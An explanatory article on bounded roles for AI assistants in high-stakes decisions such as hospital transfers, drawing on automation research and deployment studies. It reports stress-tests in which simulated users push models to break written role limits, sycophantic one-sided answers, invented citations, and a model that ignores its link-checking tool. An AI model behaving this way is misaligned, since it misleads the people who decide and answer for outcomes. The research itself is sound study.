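# Defining bounded roles for AI assistants in high-stakes human decisions: researcher, summariser, coder and critic

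## The stages of a decision and the parts a language model can do

A bounded role for an AI assistant is a stated job within a decision. It specifies what material the assistant receives, what it may produce and what it must leave alone. Bounded roles matter most in medicine, lending, law and public administration, where a named person or committee (the decider) chooses an action and answers for it. Four roles cover much of what deciders ask of a language model, and all four leave the choice of action to the decider. A researcher finds and selects evidence. A summariser shortens a record that the decider could in principle read in full. A coder turns a question into a program, spreadsheet or calculation. A critic looks for faults in a view the decider has already formed.

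A doctor on the night shift at a small hospital has a 71-year-old patient whose pneumonia is getting worse. A larger hospital ninety minutes away has an intensive care unit. Before deciding on a transfer, the doctor needs the oxygen readings in order, the relevant parts of twelve years of notes, the published outcomes for similar patients and an estimate of the risk of the journey. Preparing this information is processing, and a colleague or a machine could do it and hand over the results. The choice is whether the transfer is worth it for this patient, who has told a nurse that she wants her family near. More processing won't settle that, because it depends on how much weight each consideration deserves and on who will answer for the outcome.

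The separation is useful but imperfect. If the summary of the notes omits the remark to the nurse, the doctor still makes the choice, but with an inaccurate picture of the patient.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Further training on scored answers makes it an assistant that follows instructions, and many assistants can also search, open files and run code. The assistant still builds each answer from words that are likely to follow the text before them. The likely wording is mostly true where the training text was plentiful and consistent, but it is more easily wrong about particulars such as a dose, a date or one patient's allergy.

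A model therefore reports a wrong kidney result as fluently as a correct one. Readers can often tell that a tired junior colleague has made a mistake because the writing is muddled, but a model's fluency depends very little on whether the content is right. Search and code reduce these errors, though a model can still open the wrong document or misread what it finds.

### Ten levels and four stages

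Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and introduced a ten-level scale that researchers still use. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few of them, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules call for a report at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

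Nearly everything on that scale concerns choosing and acting. In the transfer case most of the labour comes earlier, and a single number can't describe a system that does all of the reading and none of the choosing. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in 2000 by splitting a decision into four stages:

- acquiring information (collecting the readings and notes);
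- analysing it (working out how ill the patient is and where the illness is heading);
- selecting an action (transfer, stay, or wait two hours and look again);
- carrying it out (booking the ambulance and the bed).

Each stage can be automated to a different degree, more or less independently of the others. For example, a machine might make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or the doctor might make the diagnosis and then start an automatic treatment.

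A recommendation names the action to take or ranks the options, so it belongs to the third stage. Designers of medical software have started to treat recommending as a design choice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in medical emergencies, contrasts recommendation-driven support, which is meant to solve the problem for the user, with information-driven support, which helps the user pull information together and assess hypotheses. Clinical systems have often made recommendations. The argument for information-driven support is that it may leave clinicians with more agency.

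The four roles sit on the stages roughly as follows.

| Role | Main stage | In the transfer case | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Acquiring information | Finds studies of similar patients | Selecting studies already involves judging them |
| Summariser | Acquiring and analysing | Cuts twelve years of notes to a page | Emphasis can imply an action |
| Coder | Analysing | Calculates the risk of deterioration on the road | A cut-off turns a number into a verdict |
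| Critic | Close to selecting an action | Attacks the draft plan to transfer | Objections to one option favour the others |

The critic is harder to place than the other roles. It needs a draft choice to respond to, so it works inside the third stage or right beside it. If the doctor writes "transfer tonight" and the model returns six objections, the doctor has in effect received a case for staying, even if none of the objections recommends it. A critic still differs from a recommender in two ways. First, the doctor has already made a choice unaided, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* notes that people's acceptance of AI advice can depend on whether it arrives before or after their own first decision. Second, a critic evaluates the doctor's choice without recommending another. *Keep Talking and Nobody Decides* (2025), an experiment in which 99 people used AI aids to detect misinformation,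 treats an aid that offers only evaluative support as less automated than one that gives a distinct recommendation. A critic is probably best described as low automation at a late stage.

### The evidence for stopping before the choice

The best empirical reason for separating analysis from selection comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They collected 18 experiments in which people did a task, such as supervising a process or controlling air traffic, with differing amounts of automated help. They used ranks because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes. Within each experiment, they gave manual work rank 0 and ranked a condition higher if the machine did more within a stage or took on a later stage. This rank is the "degree of automation". They then ranked the same conditions by how well people did, treating conditions as tied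 if the experiment had found no statistically significant difference between them.

Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree. It looks at every pair of conditions and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). In the version that allows for ties,

τ = (C − D) / √((n − t₁)(n − t₂)),

where n is the number of pairs and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. It runs from −1 to +1. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do equally well with the two higher ones and worse with the lowest. Two of the three pairs agree and one is a tie in performance, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The result would be the same whether the improvement was huge or barely significant. Tau captures how consistently performance moves with automation and ignores how far it moves.

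While the automation worked, routine performance tended to be better with more of it (average tau 0.51 across the 16 experiments with usable data). When it broke down and people had to take the task back, their performance tended to be worse the more automation they had been using (−0.34 across nine experiments). More automation was also associated with lower situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next (−0.29 across eleven). Reported workload fell slightly with more automation (−0.24), though results varied considerably between experiments. Researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

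The researchers then looked separately at six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with selecting an action. The trade-off was much steeper in these experiments, with tau rising to 0.68 for routine performance and falling to −0.90 for return to manual work. They suggest that people who actively choose an action stay more aware of the situation, much as people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. In their view, people lose that awareness once the machine takes over some of the choosing.

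The −0.90 deserves some caution because only two of the six experiments measured return to manual work, and the same Berlin group ran both. One is Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, whose first experiment had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some worked by hand, and others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also listed the right actions, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. Students whose aid carried out the repair had trouble returning to manual work. That would put the worst effect one stage later than the meta-analysis does.

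The same experiment also examined automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. This bias typically leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues expected more of these errors with more automated aids, but found them regardless of the degree of automation, even when the aid gave only a diagnosis. This suggests that a summariser is not safe simply because it never recommends anything. In earlier studies with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong, and most of them had not fully checked the diagnosis against readings they could have opened with a mouse click.

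One reason to keep the line before selection is a simulator study with airline pilots, published by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in 2001, which tested the effect of wrong advice. Ice can form on an aircraft's wing or on its tailplane, and the two call for different responses. One display showed pilots where the ice was, and another also gave instructions for responding to it. Both displays increased the number of correct responses when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The drop was larger with the display that gave instructions, and pilots followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice is a closer match to the transfer decision than a total breakdown is, because a doctor's assistant will seldom stop working halfway through a case but will sometimes be wrong.

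*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) complicates the advice to withhold recommendations. In its experiment, people scrutinised additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when a recommendation came with it. Limiting an assistant to analysis may therefore make people's decisions somewhat less accurate when its recommendation would have been right.

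### Does the pattern hold for experts?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, think the framework has little to offer designers of complex systems. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* points out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four gave inconsistent results for routine performance. Tau was +1 among Sarter and Schroeder's pilots, zero among air traffic controllers and among military personnel scheduling several unmanned aircraft, and −0.82 among military personnel doing a routing task outside their own expertise. The paper also cites a report from a US aviation working group on airlines that had written policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots switch individual functions on and off in combinations that don't match any fixed sequence of levels.

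Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with differing amounts of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

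Wickens had already defended the framework against an earlier critic. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) he argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off could answer doubts about its use in design. The reply to the nuclear study was more pointed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

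- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The system helping the operators went on working, so the study never tested what happens when the help itself is wrong.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, and the study gave those reports little weight.
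- With eight crews per condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real effect.
- It had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. In 2024 they proposed a wider definition of automation failure that includes cases where a system works exactly as designed but receives faulty input.

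The first of the five objections matters most for someone assigning a job to an AI assistant, because the danger is a wrong output and the nuclear study didn't include one. But the sceptics are right that the evidence on experts is thin. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the model's applicability to complex, real work settings an open issue. A hospital or bank that limits an assistant to the stages before selection is extrapolating mostly from laboratory studies of students, supported by one good study of pilots.

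Applying these experiments to language models also means extrapolating across technologies. Their designs predate language models and concern control tasks, in which a person watches a running process and has seconds or minutes to react. The doctor may have an hour, can phone a colleague, and can read the original notes. That should make checking easier, but the extra time won't help a doctor who sees no reason to check.

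The aids in those experiments also had fixed outputs. The icing display that showed only the location of the ice could not recommend an action to the pilot. A language model has no such limit built in. The doctor can ask it only for a summary of the notes and get an accurate page that ends with a line saying early transfer seems advisable. That line is a recommendation, so the summariser has moved into the third stage.

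## What a role description must say

Saying that "the AI only assists" rules out very little. CFA Institute's *Decision Architecture* (2026), a blog post for investment professionals, ends by stating that interpreting evidence and exercising judgement remain human responsibilities. An investment committee could agree with this and still open every meeting with a model's ranking of shares to buy.

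A clearer case is ChatEHR, a language model system inside the patient records at Stanford's hospitals. Patients who transfer in can bring hundreds of pages of history, and Stanford Medicine reports that one doctor hopes ChatEHR will summarise them. The system also runs an automation that, according to Stanford University (2025), can determine whether it is appropriate to move a patient to a unit at an affiliated hospital. Another Stanford Medicine page describes the transfer tool more modestly, as a scan of notes and orders that helps identify patients with certain conditions. Both the summary and the automation count as assistance, but only the automation, on the university's description, determines whether a transfer is appropriate.

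A usable role description states eight things: what inputs the model receives, what outputs it may produce, what outputs it may not produce, when in the process it is used, how its output is checked, who (by name) makes the decision, what record is kept and under what condition the model stops.

### The eight elements

The inputs are whatever the model may read, and they alone can determine much of what it produces. Duke University's hospitals run Scout, an assistant that searches and summarises one patient's record at a time. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave it. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's whole record and replaced it with a two-year window. For the 71-year-old in the transfer case, a window like that would exclude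 ten of her twelve years of notes, and a doctor who didn't know about it would take the summary as complete. Models also tend to agree with a view their user has expressed (sycophancy), so a summariser's inputs shouldn't include which way the doctor is leaning.

A role description must specify the form and length of the permitted outputs, and it must define the excluded outputs just as carefully. For a restrained role, the exclusions start with rankings of the options, verdicts and scores. A score can act as an instruction even though it may look like analysis. If a ward transfers every patient who scores above 7, an assistant that gives a patient an 8 is in effect telling staff to transfer that patient.

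Duke's designers excluded diagnosis and treatment advice from Scout, but users still asked it to "evaluate or derive" something in 14.7% of tasks, and in 43.4% of tasks from registered nurses. These figures count requests, not Scout's answers, and many of the requests may have been proper. Still, they suggest that a ban worded by subject ("no diagnosis") leaves room for judgements on every other subject, so it is safer to ban judgements as a form of output as well. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that advice outside a feature's declared scope can breach professional or regulatory limits even when it is correct. It recommends that designers make systems refuse or redirect such requests and test explicitly that they do.

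The timing in a role description is mostly a choice between before and after the person has a plan. A doctor should get a summary before making a plan and a critique after making one.

Role descriptions tend to be vague about how people should check the assistant's output. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, estimated that ChatEHR's summaries contained on average 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). Stanford advised users in its training video to verify outputs before relying on them, which is sound advice but doesn't specify which statements to compare with which documents, or who is able to do it. The choice of reviewer mattered at Duke, where clinicians testing a discharge summary in April 2026 found that the model occasionally misread doses described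 in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error.

The decider should be a named person or committee, because "the clinical team" can't explain later why the patient left or stayed. The record should let someone reconstruct what the decider saw. Duke logs each use of a saved Scout task with its response and citations, so if staff find a defect, they can work out which users it may have affected.

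Finally, the role description must include a stopping condition. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026), a checking program returns faulty clinical output to the model for up to three repairs. If the output is still faulty, the program records a failure, and the paper proposes human review as the fallback. Without such a limit, a system can keep retrying until an output passes the check, even if that output is wrong.

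### Seventeen roles and how much each decides

The four roles in this division of labour are only a few of those in use. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a language model supported a human decision, most often in medicine. They sorted the designs into 17 recurring roles and placed the roles on a spectrum from human to AI control of the decision.

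The judge, which rates an output, and the role taker, which answers as if it were an oncologist, for example, are near the AI end. Most designs that use these two roles produce a final decision or prediction. Roles such as the communicator, whose explanations a person still has to interpret, are further along. The data processor and the implicit reasoner leave more control with the human. The model's answers changed with its role when the researchers tried several roles on the same radiology reports.

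| Role | Nearest role in the taxonomy | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Knowledge checker: retrieves or confirms facts, from supplied sources or from training | Covers confirming a fact more than choosing among studies |
| Summariser | Data processor: extracts or reshapes material for a later step | The next step is often another program and not a reader |
| Coder | Formaliser: turns a problem into variables, constraints and formulas | The same model may go on to solve the problem |
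| Critic | Counterargument: argues for the next best alternative | Naming an alternative goes further than finding faults |

The implicit reasoner has no separate row because it is closer to a rule that all four roles could adopt. It points out relevant considerations and is explicitly instructed not to give a definitive decision. No other role's definition in the taxonomy includes this prohibition, and only two of the 113 papers used this role. In one of them, people discarded the model's advice disproportionately often because of the extra effort of working out the answer.

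Chappidi and colleagues also found that 48 of the papers combined at least two roles and 11 combined at least three. In the most common pair (eight papers), a language model predicted an outcome, the role called "model", and explained its own prediction. The second most common pair (four papers) was data processor and model. The researchers warn that roles that leave people in control may end up combined with more automated ones.

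Two data processors can each keep to their role descriptions and still produce a verdict together. Suppose a summariser condenses the patient's notes and offers no opinion, as its description requires. A second model, also within its description, reads the summary and returns "high risk, transfer advised". The doctor may find this verdict harder to dispute than one from a single model, because the facts she would use to question it come from the same pipeline. The limits therefore have to cover everything that reaches the decider, and a person should read the summary before any other program does.

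### Choosing which decisions need limits

Writing all eight elements for every use of a model would waste effort. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), offers a way to choose which uses need them all. It draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies and sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer remains given the data. Risk is how much damage a wrong answer does, and how hard it is to reverse.

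| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts and learns within preset rules; a person watches the patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set the guardrails, monitor the AI's actions and handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI frame the problem together; people judge the results |
| Strategic | High | High | People frame the decision and own its outcome; AI supports the work between |

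The transfer is a strategic decision in this scheme, even though it concerns one patient, because two good doctors could disagree about it and an ambulance journey that goes badly can't be undone. Booking the ambulance afterwards is consequential rather than strategic, because an error would be serious but there is a right address. A full role description is most worth writing for decisions in the bottom row.

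The matrix is less useful for deciding where the limits should go. Sebastian and colleagues divide a decision into framing it, acting on it and learning from the result, but their "acting" includes everything from gathering information through recommending to execution, so it covers all four decision stages. Their main example is the telecoms company One New Zealand, where an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps) recommends how to manage power across the network and people decide. A recommendation is therefore acceptable even in the most sensitive quadrant. The company also requires a named business owner for every agent it deploys. That is a good rule, but the owner is responsible for the tool, and somebody else may have to answer for the particular decision. The briefing is based on executives' accounts and doesn't compare outcomes, so it is best used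 as a sorting aid.

### A role description for the transfer case

Here is a first version for the summariser, of the kind a careful hospital might write.

| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Inputs | This patient's entire record, including nursing notes and tonight's readings. No other patient's data and no draft plan. |
| Permitted outputs | One page: current problems, most important first, then past illnesses, medicines, allergies, oxygen readings and the patient's recorded wishes. Every statement links to its source. |
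| Excluded outputs | The page contains no recommendation, no ranking of transfer against staying, no verdict on fitness to travel and no risk score. |
| Moment | After the doctor has examined the patient and before she writes a plan. |
| Check | The doctor opens the source of every reading, medicine and wish she relies on, and reads the last day's nursing notes in full. |
| Decider | The doctor on duty, by name. |
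| Record | The system stores the page, a list of the documents the model read, the model's version and the doctor's corrections. |
| Stop and hand back | If a document won't open, or two entries conflict on an allergy or on the patient's wishes, the model reports the problem and produces no summary. The doctor reads the originals. |

The phrase "most important first" leaves a loophole. The exclusions forbid ranking the options, but the model must still rank the facts, which requires a judgement about what matters to the transfer. A page that starts with failing lungs and ends with the patient's wish to stay near her family already favours the transfer. The hospital can close this loophole by fixing the order of the headings, listing entries by date, quoting readings and wishes word for word, and requiring "none found" under any empty heading. Duke responded to its dose errors in a similar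 way, rewriting the task so that Scout reproduced medication information verbatim and did no dose calculations. It later extended the rule to all users. The drawback of a fixed layout is that the page no longer highlights the important line, so the doctor has to find it herself.

The other loophole is that the exclusions apply only to "the page", so the doctor can read it and then type "would you move her?" into the same window. Shah and colleagues describe the range of tasks open to users of ChatEHR's chat window as unbounded. Scout was narrower during the Duke study because it handled each task separately, with no conversation and no memory of earlier requests. The hospital could extend the exclusions to everything the tool produces and replace the chat window with a single button that requests the summary. The button is the better protection because it doesn't depend on the model declining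 to answer.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the software

A model processes a limit in its prompt along with the rest of its input, so the limit usually influences the answer but can't guarantee it. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested how well such limits hold by giving three models written roles, including tutor, financial adviser and job interviewer. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, played plausible users whose goals conflicted with the role, such as a student who wants the answer now, and also scored each reply. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, clearly broke the tutor's rule against supplying solutions in 83.6% of conversations and the interviewer's rule on structured assessment in 81.1%. The conversations lasted only eight turns, and most clear breaches came early.

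Those rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, since the method searches for users who will cause a breach, and stronger models may do better. The more informative finding is that breaches were concentrated where the role required the model to withhold help that the user wanted. A tired doctor who asks a summariser for its opinion is asking for that kind of help.

Even the format of an answer is unreliable if only the prompt specifies it. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) described a required format to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed an automatic check. In the most common failure, the model wrapped its answer in formatting marks that the checking program rejected. When the marks were removed, only 48% of those answers passed, and the rest had broken another rule, usually a length limit.

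Software can enforce the form instead. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic convert the form into a grammar and, at each step, let the model choose only words or symbols that the grammar allows. If the form has fields for a date, a reading and a source, the model has nowhere to add a paragraph of advice. The method can fail on long forms, and one with 369 fields produced no valid output. The model also can't skip a difficult item if its field is compulsory, which is another reason to allow "none found" as an entry.

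A fixed form controls where words go much more than what they mean, so a free-text field called "summary" can still hold a recommendation. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats the wording of field names as a way of instructing the model, so the labels matter too. A field called "concerns about staying" would prompt the model to argue for transfer, while "events since admission" would not.

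*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) combines both kinds of limit in a prototype critic for student essays. The output form for its stricter persona has room only for four questions and four excerpts from the essay. The server deletes any excerpt that doesn't match the essay exactly. Suggestions for revision stay locked until the student has written a defence, which a program checks for length, reasoning words and relevance to the question. Software enforces these limits, but the ban on words such as "weak" and "insufficient" exists only in the prompt, and the critic can still convey the same judgement through a pointed question.

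Enforced limits can have bugs. Scout's software was supposed to prevent any answer without supporting evidence, but in May 2026 Duke's developers found a rare case in which the search could fail partway through and leave Scout to write its answer without evidence. The software checked for evidence only once, at the end of the search step, so an unsupported answer could in principle have got through. The developers moved the check to the last step before the answer and added two tests that run before every release.

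Withholding access is the firmest limit. A summariser that can only read one record and write one page can't book an ambulance, whatever it writes. Access controls can also protect the inputs. Duke's security testers tried to extract data across patients through Scout and failed.

None of these controls detects a misleading omission. A page could list six correct oxygen readings, each with a working link, and still leave out a remark the patient made to the nurse. The check in the transfer case therefore requires the doctor to read the last day's nursing notes in full, including the parts the summary doesn't mention.

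## The researcher: finding and choosing the evidence

Omissions are harder to notice in the researcher's work than in a summariser's. Given enough time, the doctor in the transfer case could read all twelve years of her patient's notes and find whatever a summary had left out. But when she asks an assistant for studies of similar patients, she has no complete set of studies to compare with its answer.

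Companies usually sell assistants of this type as "deep research" agents. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic sequence. The system retrieves documents that probably contain parts of the answer and passes them to a language model with the user's question. The model then writes a long answer with citations that link to the sources. A research agent repeats this cycle several times, and what it reads in one round affects what it searches for next.

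### From question to report

| Step | In the transfer case | Choice | Can the doctor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the question | "Does transfer help?" becomes survival, risk of the journey and length of stay | Which sub-questions matter | Only if the product shows its plan |
| Search | The agent sends queries to a search engine or database | Wording, and where to look | Seldom in the report, though some products show searches as they run |
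| Pick pages | It opens 12 of 200 results | Which to open, and when to stop | She sees the pages it cites, but usually not the ones it passed over |
| Extract passages | It takes a survival figure from a study | Which figure, for which patients | Only by opening the study |
| Write the report | It puts survival first and the journey last | Order, emphasis and confidence | She sees the text, but not what the model dropped |
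| Attach citations | It links each claim to a study | Which source goes with which claim | Yes |

The doctor sees the last step most clearly, but the searches and the choice of pages determine what the report can contain. Some systems also divide the steps among several agents, so the agent that writes the report may accurately repeat a note that an earlier agent got wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore samples sentences from every agent in three open-source research systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q, and checks each agent's work separately. A hospital could do the same only if its system kept the intermediate notes.

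### Four failures, two of which a citation check can catch

Suppose the assistant's report favours transfer. It could mislead the doctor in four ways:

- Invented source: the report cites a trial of ambulance transfers that nobody ever ran.
- Unsupported claim: it cites a real study for a fall in deaths, but the study measured only length of stay.
- Missing source: the assistant never found the one large study of patients over 70.
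- Slanted selection: it describes six studies in which transferred patients did better, all correctly, and leaves out five in which they did no better.

To check a report's citations, a reviewer opens each cited source and compares it with the claim. This exposes invented sources and unsupported claims, but not relevant sources missing from the report, so a slanted selection of sources passes if every citation is correct.

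The usual measures don't detect this problem either. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues define citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement. In their example, four of seven citations are correct, so the accuracy is 57%. The slanted report in the transfer example would score 100%.

They also measure "citation thoroughness", which is the number of correct citations divided by the number of cases in which a listed source supports a statement. The illustration has four correct citations and ten such cases, so thoroughness is 4/10. Despite its name, the measure doesn't detect omitted studies, because it counts only the sources that the assistant listed.

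DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of 100 research tasks, comes closer. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the benchmark measures citation accuracy and the average number of supported citations per task, and grades how broadly and deeply a report covers its topic. The coverage grade could penalise a gap if the grader knows what is missing. But a report can raise its count of supported citations by adding more studies from the same side, so that count does not guard against gaps.

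### Invented sources

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited on DeepResearch Bench. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy from any date. By that measure, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these addresses may have belonged to real pages that it never saved.

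The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The gap comes mostly from Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the two agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of those it supplied. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

Those systems date from 2024 and 2025. Rao and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on a larger set of questions written by experts, and 8.2% of the web addresses failed to open. Medicine was a weak subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 17.4% in medicine and 4.0% in mathematics, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 5.3% in medicine.

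This failure is largely fixable. When the three models could use a tool to test links and correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but most of those in a sample turned out to be live. The fix also depends on the model acting on the results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check and then kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

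Invented references have already reached a court ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge had signed it. Neither had looked up the two cases. The appeal court suspected that generative AI had invented them but couldn't confirm it. In the better-known *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Rao and colleagues mention, citations invented by ChatGPT appeared in a lawyer's brief but not in a ruling, and the court sanctioned the lawyer.

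### Unsupported claims

A working link shows only that a page exists. To find out whether pages supported the claims attached to them, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Of these, 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology, and 168 were debate questions. A language model, GPT-5 by default, split the answers into statements and compared each one with the text of the listed sources. These are the results for the research modes:

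| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% (40.3% in the paper's text) | 53.6% | 80.1% |

Even in the best row, a reader has a lot to check. GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations. At 79% accuracy, around 40 of those would point to a source that doesn't support the statement. A doctor who checked five at random would probably find at least one bad citation, but she wouldn't know which of the unchecked ones were also bad.

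The audit's figures are less precise than they look. On 100 test items, the verdicts of the automated judge, GPT-5, on factual support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators, and some of the products it judged came from its own maker. Perplexity's results are also hard to explain. If its sources supported almost none of the relevant statements, most of its correct citations must have been attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The products have also changed since 2025. The audit is good evidence that cited claims need checking, but weaker evidence about which product to buy.

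### Missing sources and slanted selections

Researchers have measured omissions much less, because measuring them requires knowing what there was to find. One solution is to choose a fixed set of documents in advance. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models carry out projects using thousands of scattered messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the top performer, met every criterion on 3% of tasks. Models can miss criteria for reasons other than overlooking a file, so the result doesn't measure search alone.

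A closed collection also makes it possible to measure slant. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, score each document from −1 (evidence against a claim) to +1 (evidence for it), then compare the average for the documents an agent reads with the average for the whole collection. Suppose a collection has ten studies of transfer, five at +1 and five at −1, so its average is 0. If the agent reads three of the studies at +1 and one at −1, the average for what it reads is +0.5, and an accurate report on those four will lean towards transfer.

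The slant can reinforce itself, because a favourable study early on may prompt the agent to search for more of the same, open more favourable results and stop before it finds a contrary one. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a public research agent and 36 debate questions. They ran the agent in pairs with the same documents and opening query, but ranked supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, the agent was issuing different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had opened a different sequence of documents in 75.0%. After the agent had read two documents, their average stance fell in a different category (for, against or neutral) from that of the whole collection in 49% of runs.

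These rankings were deliberately lopsided, and an ordinary search engine would probably do less damage. The effect was also smaller in medicine. With two other models and questions from medical reviews, reversing the order moved the average by 0.24 after four rounds, compared with 0.58 after two rounds for the debate questions.

Xiao and colleagues propose a statistical correction. Before the search, a separate model predicts every document's score. Each document that the agent opens then adjusts the average prediction:

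estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for all N documents, K is the maximum number of search rounds, Y is the actual score of the document opened in a round and m is its predicted score. The agent had probability p of picking that document and probability s of still searching by then. Suppose the predictions for ten studies are all 0.2, and in a single round the agent opens a study that scores +1. If the study was at the top of the list and had a 40% chance of being picked, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.8/(10 × 0.4) = 0.4. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate is 1.0. A favourable study therefore counts for less when the agent was more likely to open it. Because estimates from short searches vary so much, the full method moves them partway back towards the prediction.

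On the debate questions, the correction reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone, made before the search began, had an error of 0.24, so nearly all of the improvement came from taking the whole collection into account. In the medical reviews, the documents the agent had read were a better guide than the predictions, and the correction reduced the error by only 9.2%. The method also needs a fixed collection and a record of the probabilities, and a doctor has neither when an assistant searches the open web.

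The wording of a question can introduce a slant before the search starts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked leading questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked points for either side. Every research mode gave one-sided answers more than half the time. GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite framings of the same debate, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy. Even when a question deserves a one-sided answer, the side shouldn't depend on the framing. The doctor should therefore ask what happens to patients like hers with and without transfer, rather than why transfer would help.

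### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A researcher has to recognise which findings matter as well as find documents. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested this on tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round published in October, where six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

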